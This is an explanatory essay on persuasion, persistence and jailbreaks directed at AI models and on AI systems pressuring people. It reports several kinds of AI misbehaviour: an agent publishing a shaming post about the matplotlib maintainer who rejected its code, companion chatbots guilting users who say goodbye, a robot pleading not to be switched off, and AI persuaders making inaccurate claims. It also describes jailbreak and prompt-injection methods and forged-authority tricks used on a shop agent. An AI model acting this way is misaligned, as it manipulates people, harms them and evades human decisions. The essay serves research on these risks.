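Developers publish such figures mainly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with strong prompt injections. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

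Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety tests, in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards reduced the success rate for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without those safeguards.

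These success rates rise quickly, but far less than they would if every attempt had the same chance. At a constant 4.7%, a hundred attempts on Opus 4.5 would succeed about 99% of the time. The published figures imply that, after earlier failures, the chance of success at the next attempt averaged about 3.9% from the second attempt to the tenth, and about 0.65% from the eleventh to the hundredth. For Opus 4.6, a constant 17.8% chance would have produced a 79% success rate after eight attempts instead of 200. Much of this is probably because some test scenarios are presumably easier to attack than others, so those that withstand the early attempts tend to be the harder ones.

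We can learn almost nothing from these figures about persistence within one conversation. In tests like these, each attempt normally starts a new conversation with a different attack, so the model doesn't remember resisting earlier ones. Many of the failed attacks also don't involve a refusal, since a model can ignore a hidden instruction and carry on with its task.

A score for a single attempt can mislead. A buyer who saw only the 4.7% would think Opus 4.5 much safer than a buyer who saw the 63% would. VentureBeat compared safety documents from 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 at one, ten and a hundred attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

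Newer models resist these attacks better. In a Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. None of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5.

Even a perfect record of resisting manipulation is limited evidence that an AI system is secure. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about a public challenge in June in which 6,000 attempts to manipulate an AI assistant failed. He still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a better method might get through. Those 6,000 failures are compatible with a success rate of 0.05% per attempt, and at that rate another 6,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

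Repeating an ordinary request in a new chat can also work by luck, because models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful requests in 20 random configurations each. The model's decision changed at least once for 32% of the requests, and 16.8% of all replies were not full refusals. If every request had been equally likely to get such a reply, about 97% of them would have produced mixed results instead of 32%, so the variation is concentrated in a minority of requests.

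In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts to six models, then repeated the refused prompts, except the most harmful group, four times in new chats. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of the refused prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals. Most refusals therefore seem to be stable, even when the request is fairly harmless.

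### A refusal earlier in the same conversation

Within one chat, a model reads its earlier refusal along with the new request. It could refuse again for consistency, or a smaller request could look reasonable compared with the one it refused. In August 2026, Jordan tested this on nine models using the door-in-the-face technique, which follows a refused large request with a smaller one. Cialdini and colleagues had tested the technique on people by asking them to chaperone a trip to the zoo.

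The experiment used 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Models often decline to answer these because they would be guessing. Jordan put every question to each model both directly and after an opening request, which was either a more extreme version of the question or an extreme request on an unrelated topic. The models usually refused the opening request. The table shows, for five of the nine models, the share of conversations in which the model answered the milder question.

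| Model | Asked directly | After an extreme request on another topic | After an extreme version of the same request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 44.0% | 65.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.8% | 0.3% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 35.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.8% | 33.0% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.2% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

Refusing an unrelated request made two of the nine models, Opus 5 and Opus 4.5, more likely to answer afterwards. It made five significantly less likely to answer and had no clear effect on the other two. But the refusal itself may not have caused the drop in those five, because all nine models also complied less after answering a harmless opening question.

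Moving to a milder version of the same request always worked better than switching topics, although the difference was tiny for Gemini. This resembles the human tendency to reward a concession. But Opus 5 had often partly answered the extreme request already. When it had fully refused, the gain over asking directly was still large, at 27 to 34 points depending on how the questions are weighted.

Starting with a larger request didn't make any model significantly more likely to comply in the cases that matter more for safety. Jordan tested this with prompts from public tests that the models had sometimes refused, most of which asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan replaced 265 of these prompts with requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263 of them.

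Jordan never had a user simply repeat a refused request in the same chat, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of repetition alone. Two works Jordan cites point in different directions. In a 2025 study, attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal, but much of this drop could be because the refused requests were ones the model was already more likely to keep refusing. Nogueira and colleagues (2026) found that sustained persuasion after a refusal can override a model's safeguards.

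Developers also test longer conversations, but often describe the results without giving figures. Anthropic says Opus 5 handled harmful requests over several turns similarly to Opus 4.8. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Refusing a first harmful request and holding firm later in the conversation may therefore be partly separate skills.

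### What people try in real conversations

Laboratory attacks may be unlike anything ordinary users do. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) exam
ines what people actually type, using six public datasets with a total of 2,224,629 conversations. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. About two million of the conversations came from LMSYS and WildChat, which record general use of chatbots. The others included conversations from two years of the hacker conference DEF CON and from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their most striking ChatGPT exchanges.

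The researchers measured the complexity of each message in about a dozen ways, including its length, the variety of its vocabulary, how easy it was to read, how compressible it was, how predictable it was to another language model, and how many people and things a reader had to keep in mind. They compared normal conversations with successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks in a sample of 103,981 conversations.

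Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chats. Only 3 of 36 comparisons showed a small difference, and none showed a larger one. The largest was in length, with an effect size of 0.20, which means that a message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than a normal one about 60% of the time. Conversations from hackers looked much like those from the general public. In WildChat, users' messages stayed about as toxic over time, while the chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023. Creo and colleagues attribute that drop to updated models.

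Their definition of a jailbreak is a serious weakness. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user's were. This method could count someone who trades insults with a chatbot for fun as a successful attacker, and would count someone who politely obtained dangerous instructions as a normal user. The share of "attempts" that succeeded, about a third, is therefore not a usable success rate.

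Because the analysis scores messages individually, someone who sent the same short demand 30 times would look no more sophisticated than someone who sent it once. The result therefore fits users who persist, plead or just ask. It also covers only what people wrote themselves or copied, not automated attacks, which can search through huge numbers of unnatural phrasings. Creo and colleagues warn that publishing more sophisticated methods could let ordinary users use them.

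### Cialdini's principles on AI models

Experiments can separate the tactics that real conversations mix together. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested co-author Robert Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion in 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers asked the model to insult the user and to explain how to make restricted substances, both of which it was supposed to refuse. They compared messages that used each principle with similar messages that didn't. Overall, using a principle raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0%.

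Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. All three models reason before answering, but they are their makers' smaller and cheaper models. This time all 126,000 conversations were about restricted substances, and compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. The table gives the rates for the insult request in 2025 and for the substances in 2026.

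| Principle | 2025, without it | 2025, with it | 2026, without it | 2026, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

The differences within each pair are good evidence that wording can change whether a model refuses. In the 2026 study, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But the order of the principles means little. In 2025, messages without a principle got the model to give the insult from 2% to 90% of the time, a wider range than any principle produced. Meincke and colleagues warn against reading their results as a ranking.

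The overall rates don't apply to dangerous requests in general, because the researchers in the 2026 study deliberately chose substances that the models sometimes explained and sometimes refused to explain. The figures don't show whether persuasion would work on a request that a model refuses every time.

Commitment had the largest effect in both studies. It involves asking twice, but the model grants a related request first, which makes it almost the opposite of persistence after a refusal. Jordan compares the two on the same version of GPT-5 mini. Having the model grant a related request first raised the share of requests it didn't refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%, while the refuse-then-retreat sequence raised compliance by 5.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant. The requests differed, so the gap is only suggestive, but it doesn't support the idea that a refusal is a useful first step.

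Neither study included plain repetition or pleading. Unity, which appeals to a close relationship, is the closest to an emotional appeal, but it contains no distress or guilt.

Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, describes newer models as harder to sway. The average effect fell from about 39 points to 16, but the later study also left out the request for an insult, which was an easier one, so the fall doesn't reflect progress in training alone. The reasoning models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that a user was flattering them, which suggests one way they might resist.

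### A shop that gave away its stock

Asking a model for discounts is a milder test than asking it about drug synthesis, but people can keep trying to persuade it for much longer. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by workplace chat. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

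Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that staff "cajoled" the model into issuing numerous discount codes. Other customers then used those discounts to get their quoted prices reduced. The model also gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the model agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

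The same model refused the same customers when they tried to order sensitive items or get instructions for making harmful substances, so its weakness was specific to prices.

That November, Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try to manipulate a similar shop. In Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, the model kept to its rules while only a few colleagues had access, but its resistance weakened after nearly 70 joined the chat. A reporter, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages convincing it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. It then announced a giveaway that was meant to last a day. A colleague, Rob Barry, cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, so it set every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes". The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

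Long's 140 messages are the clearest example of persistence in these cases, but she used them to build a false identity for the machine, not to repeat a demand for free snacks. Barry's fake rule apparently took far less effort. Stern doesn't describe anyone getting free goods by pleading.

The journalists also tried a newer version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a second AI model as its chief executive. At first it rejected requests for lower prices. Long then produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the chief executive's powers. Both models accepted them, and everything was free again.

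Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the models might have lost track of their goals because the conversations had grown so long. This would be a form of attrition, but any long chat, even a friendly one, could have the same effect. Anthropic also said that the shop's model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Project Vend* follow-up (December 2025) reports that after the company introduced newer models and an AI chief executive at its shops, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of giveaways halved.

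The AI chief executive deserves little of the credit. It rejected more than a hundred of the shop model's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the lost revenue moved to another category. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A second approver helps only if a story that fools the first is unlikely to fool the second.

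Changes to procedure helped more. Anthropic required the shop model to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and let it see what it had paid for each item. The model could also collect payment before ordering. These measures made its prices higher and more realistic, although Anthropic changed too many things at once to measure how much each one helped. Staff had also begun to tire of asking for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the model was still as easy to persuade.

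False claims still worked on the improved model. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole section of the company. The model believed the claim and eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was the new chief executive.

### A prize that hundreds of messages failed to win

Freysa was an AI agent that guarded a pot of cryptocurrency in a public contest in November 2024. Anyone who got Freysa to hand over the money could keep it. Its instructions said that sending the money would mean failure, no matter what anyone told it, and that this rule could never change. Players paid for every message, and 70% of the fees went into the pot.

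People trying to win a prize pot posed as security auditors and made philosophical and emotional appeals, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. The pot had reached $47,316 after 482 attempts by 195 people when somebody won it with a technical trick rather than a plea.

The contest was more a test of many people asking than of one person asking repeatedly. Players averaged about two and a half messages each, and persistence was expensive because the price of a message rose from $10 to almost $450. The Block doesn't report how many messages were emotional, so the contest doesn't provide a failure rate for pleading. A player won a later round by getting the agent to say "I love you", but that was the stated aim of the game and broke no rule.

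### Why the shop gave way and Freysa didn't

The contrast between the shop and Freysa is smaller than it seems, because the journalists got their biggest successes with false rules and forged papers, and Anthropic's word "cajoled" could mean any mixture of pleading, joking and bargaining by its own staff. Still, some kind of coaxing evidently got discounts from the shop, while hundreds of messages got nothing from Freysa.

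The amount of money at stake is an unlikely explanation. Freysa guarded far more than the shop lost, which should have attracted more determined players. Both sets of instructions also described losing the money as a failure or a bankruptcy.

How explicit the rule was probably mattered more. The shop model was free to set prices, so it could grant a discount without breaking any rule, and one more small discount always looked affordable. Freysa could not send even a little of the money to someone with a sad story without breaking its rule. The shop model's refusal to supply harmful substances also suggests that explicitness mattered, because the model and the customers were the same and only the request differed. But developers also train models specifically to refuse such requests, so a written rule against discounts might not have worked as well.

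An explicit rule also has to hold when someone claims the authority to change it. The improved shop required its chief executive's approval for financial decisions, but a forged board resolution got around that requirement. Freysa's instructions ruled out any change in advance, so no resolution, forged or genuine, could authorize one. A real business would find this inconvenient because it sometimes has to change its rules.

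Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it act more like a friend than a shopkeeper. That fits Claude's eagerness to agree when it ran the shop, but Freysa's underlying model was presumably trained to be helpful too. Such training may cause problems mainly where the instructions allow the model to be generous.

Andon Labs could test these explanations by running many copies of the same simulated shop. Half would have a general instruction to make a profit, and half would have a rule never to sell below cost. Simulated customers would either plead or repeat their request in neutral words, with the same number of attempts in both groups. If pleading led to more discounts than neutral requests only under the general instruction, discretion would be the better explanation. A simpler remedy for a real shop is checkout software that rejects any price below cost unless a person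 approves it.

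## Machines that plead with people

In the shops that Anthropic ran, people coaxed a machine into giving way, but machines can also sway people by pleading. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, had 85 people, nearly all of them students, plan a week and play a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. After about ten minutes, an experimenter told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. With 43 participants chosen at random, the robot then said "Please do not switch me off!" and that it was scared of the dark. Thirteen of the 43 left it on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea.

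The difference is 28 percentage points, but the groups were small, so the true effect could be anywhere from about 13 to 43 points. People who switched the robot off hesitated for an average of 10.0 seconds after a plea and 4.7 seconds without one.

People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when the robot had been businesslike until it pleaded. When it had joked and chatted about its birthday before pleading, they hesitated for only 6.2 seconds. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that an outburst from a businesslike machine puzzled people, who needed time to make sense of it. Hesitation is therefore a doubtful measure of reluctance. The robot's manner made no significant difference to whether people left it on.

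The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether the robot would keep talking to them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

Pity was the most common reason for leaving the robot on, but the experiment doesn't show how much the emotion in the robot's plea added. No group heard the robot calmly ask to stay on, for instance because it was still saving data. People often agree to plain requests, so a calm one might have worked nearly as well.

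People could also leave the robot on without losing anything or breaking a rule. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues replaced Milgram's learner with a robot. Every participant followed the experimenter's instructions to shock the robot, up to 450 volts, while showing compassion for it. Pity may change what people do mainly when nobody is pressing them to ignore it.

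### Chatbots that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, extras or advertising, so they have a reason to keep users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. An AI model played the user, chatted for four exchanges and said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and judged each reply to the goodbye.

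On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The most common kind, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Another fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no manipulative replies.

These percentages apply only when a user says goodbye, since users who just close the app never see the reply. In records from three chat services, people typed a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations.

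De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a bot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, assigned at random, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, though the neutral reply was slightly different, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

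| Jessie's reply | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages per person | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer first | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

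The needy plea kept people 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye, the smallest gain of the five, and raised their intention to quit by 24 points. The promise of one more thing to say kept them 82 seconds longer without raising their intention to quit.

De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative farewells increased engagement by up to 14 times. The figure is so high because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. Curious people also had to write back to hear what Jessie wanted to say, which gave the promise an advantage.

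Guilt did not explain why people stayed. Curiosity helped explain why the promise worked, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after every manipulative reply. These results resemble O'Keefe's finding that heavy-handed guilt appeals persuade people less.

People who stayed longer did not necessarily give in. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people wrote back after a manipulative reply, and about three quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person told Jessie that it had "been more than enough" and kept reassuring it while trying to leave. Similarly, a help-desk agent who stayed on the line but kept refusing a caller's request would still be following the rule, although the caller would get more chances to ask.

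Some participants complained about Jessie on Reddit, calling it "clingy", "whiny" and "possessive", and one said it reminded them of former "friends". These complaints prompted De Freitas and colleagues to run the experiment on quitting. Its participants only imagined using the app, so their answers may overstate how many would really leave.

The weak result for needy pleas may not apply to long relationships. Few people would feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they had first used 15 minutes earlier. A further experiment found that the promise of one more thing to say worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, but the experiment didn't test needy pleas or relationships lasting months.

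### The users who pleaded for GPT-4o

Many ChatGPT users had a long history with one model. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, with GPT-5 and removed the old model from most users' menus. Protests began within hours. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, VentureBeat reported.

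In this case people pleaded with a company on the model's behalf. The model made no plea itself, but its manner helped to prompt theirs. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. A developer could then find it hard to withdraw a model because users are attached to it, even if the model has never argued against being withdrawn.

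Retiring a product isn't usually a safeguard, but retiring GPT-4o had something in common with one, because OpenAI has described GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o.

Distress was only part of the pressure on OpenAI. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described work that depended on it, and some did both. Many writers also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are a poor guide to how the average user felt.

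Users were also cancelling their subscriptions, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. A company losing customers has a reason to change its mind even if it isn't moved by their distress. OpenAI (2026) later said it reversed the decision because some paying users had told it they needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The first reason is an ordinary business argument and the second is closer to a plea, but OpenAI didn't say which mattered more.

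OpenAI's second attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. The company announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from regular use in ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The protests hadn't stopped. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026.

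OpenAI's explanation was that newer models now had more of the warmth and creative ability users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage probably understates demand, since OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. If one user in twenty paid (an invented figure), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even so, far fewer people stood to lose the model than in August, and they had two weeks' warning.

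The pleading and the cancellations together delayed the retirement by about six months. There is no sign that persistence wore OpenAI down, because the company gave in within days and then refused months of further requests. But circumstances had changed too much between the two decisions for this to be a fair test of whether persistence works.

### An agent that tried to shame a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent directly pressured a person. Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a charting library for the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. To limit a surge of poor AI-generated code, they require a human who understands each contribution to be involved in submitting it. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster, and Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected it.

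The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he writes that the agent researched his past contributions and personal information, and presented invented details as fact. The post accused him of prejudice and of feeling threatened by AI, and argued that maintainers should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. The agent thus combined an argument with an attempt to shame him into changing his mind.

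Shambaugh didn't change it. He could cite a rule, and he had another reason to refuse this submission. The maintainers had labelled the task a "good first issue", as Willison noted at the time. Shambaugh explains that he had found the improvement himself and spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a new programmer could learn from doing it. That objection applied however good the code was. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

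The attack worked better on other readers. By an informal count, about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. Those readers had no rule to enforce and had often seen only one side, but their comments could still put pressure on a maintainer who cares what strangers think. Shambaugh believes such an attack would already work against "the right person", though his own case doesn't show this.

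The agent may not have acted alone. Its anonymous operator later came forward and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator had given the agent little supervision and often told it to respond to comments without asking first. Its personality file included instructions not to "stand down" or let people intimidate it. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

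The agent soon posted an apology, but it kept submitting code to other projects. A large number of requests may threaten the maintainers' rule more than attempts to shame them, because reviewers who see many requests can stop reading them closely, as people do with coding agents' permission prompts.

### Facts against other kinds of persuasion

Neither public episode can show whether a different approach would have worked better. Studies of political persuasion offer much stronger evidence, because researchers can assign the approach at random. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models. The conversations covered 707 political issues. The model tried to move each person towards a particular position, and people rated their agreement with it on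 a 100-point scale before and after. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.8 points compared with a control group. An August 2024 version moved it by 8.6 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

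Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models' instructions. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised this by 27%, to 10.6 points. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by only 1.4 points. Two strategies did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws on personal experience and sympathetic listening. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

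Persuasive conversations tended to contain more checkable claims, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence may also have sounded more confident or organised its case better.

The emphasis on facts made the models less accurate. When instructed to focus on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were accurate 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. Conversations with that combination contained about 22 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate.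 An average conversation contained about one false claim, compared with between six and seven in these.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell slightly further but it became no more persuasive. Errors may become more common as a model makes more claims. Someone who wanted an honest persuader might be able to reduce its errors without making it much less persuasive, although the experiments don't show how.

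Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might become more persuasive than even the best human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. The following year, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions.

In these experiments, facts changed political opinions more effectively than several other strategies, but none of the strategies used guilt or distress, so the results don't show that facts work better than pleading. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to talk. In ordinary life, many people would end the conversation long before a model had made twenty claims.

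### Changing an opinion and breaking a rule

A ten-point shift in political opinion doesn't mean that ten employees in a hundred would break a rule. Opinions can shift a little at a time, and people risk nothing by changing a survey answer. An employee asked to reset a password either does it or doesn't, and may lose their job for doing it.

A modest shift could still matter if many employees are close to giving in. Suppose that willingness to skip a check follows a bell curve with an average of 20 on a 100-point scale and a standard deviation of 15, and that only people above 50 actually skip it. About 2% of employees would do so. If a conversation moved everyone up by ten points, about 9% would. Most would still refuse, but the attacker's chance of success would be four times as high. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that willingness to break a rule moves as easily as a political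 opinion.)

A more basic difference is that many rules are supposed to hold whatever the guard thinks of the case, so persuading a guard who follows such a rule strictly achieves nothing. Shambaugh agreed that the improvement was worth suggesting, but he still rejected the agent's code. A help-desk worker can be convinced that a caller is genuine and still insist on ringing the number on file.

The resemblance is closer when the guard has to judge a fact. If the rule is to help genuine employees, an attacker only has to change the agent's belief about who is calling. A model that can produce a stream of specific, plausible claims might be very good at that, particularly if the agent can't check them during the call. This would be pretexting supported by argument. The political experiments give some reason to worry about it, although they didn't measure it, since nobody in them was guarding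 anything.

People can also act against their judgement without changing it. A student who pities a robot can leave it on while knowing that it is a machine. Appeals to feeling may therefore sometimes succeed where an argument would fail. However, the students were allowed to leave the robot on, and most of them still switched it off. In the role-played "AI box" games, one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The transcripts of the best-known games are unpublished, so it is unclear whether pleading, argument or something else persuaded the players who gave in.
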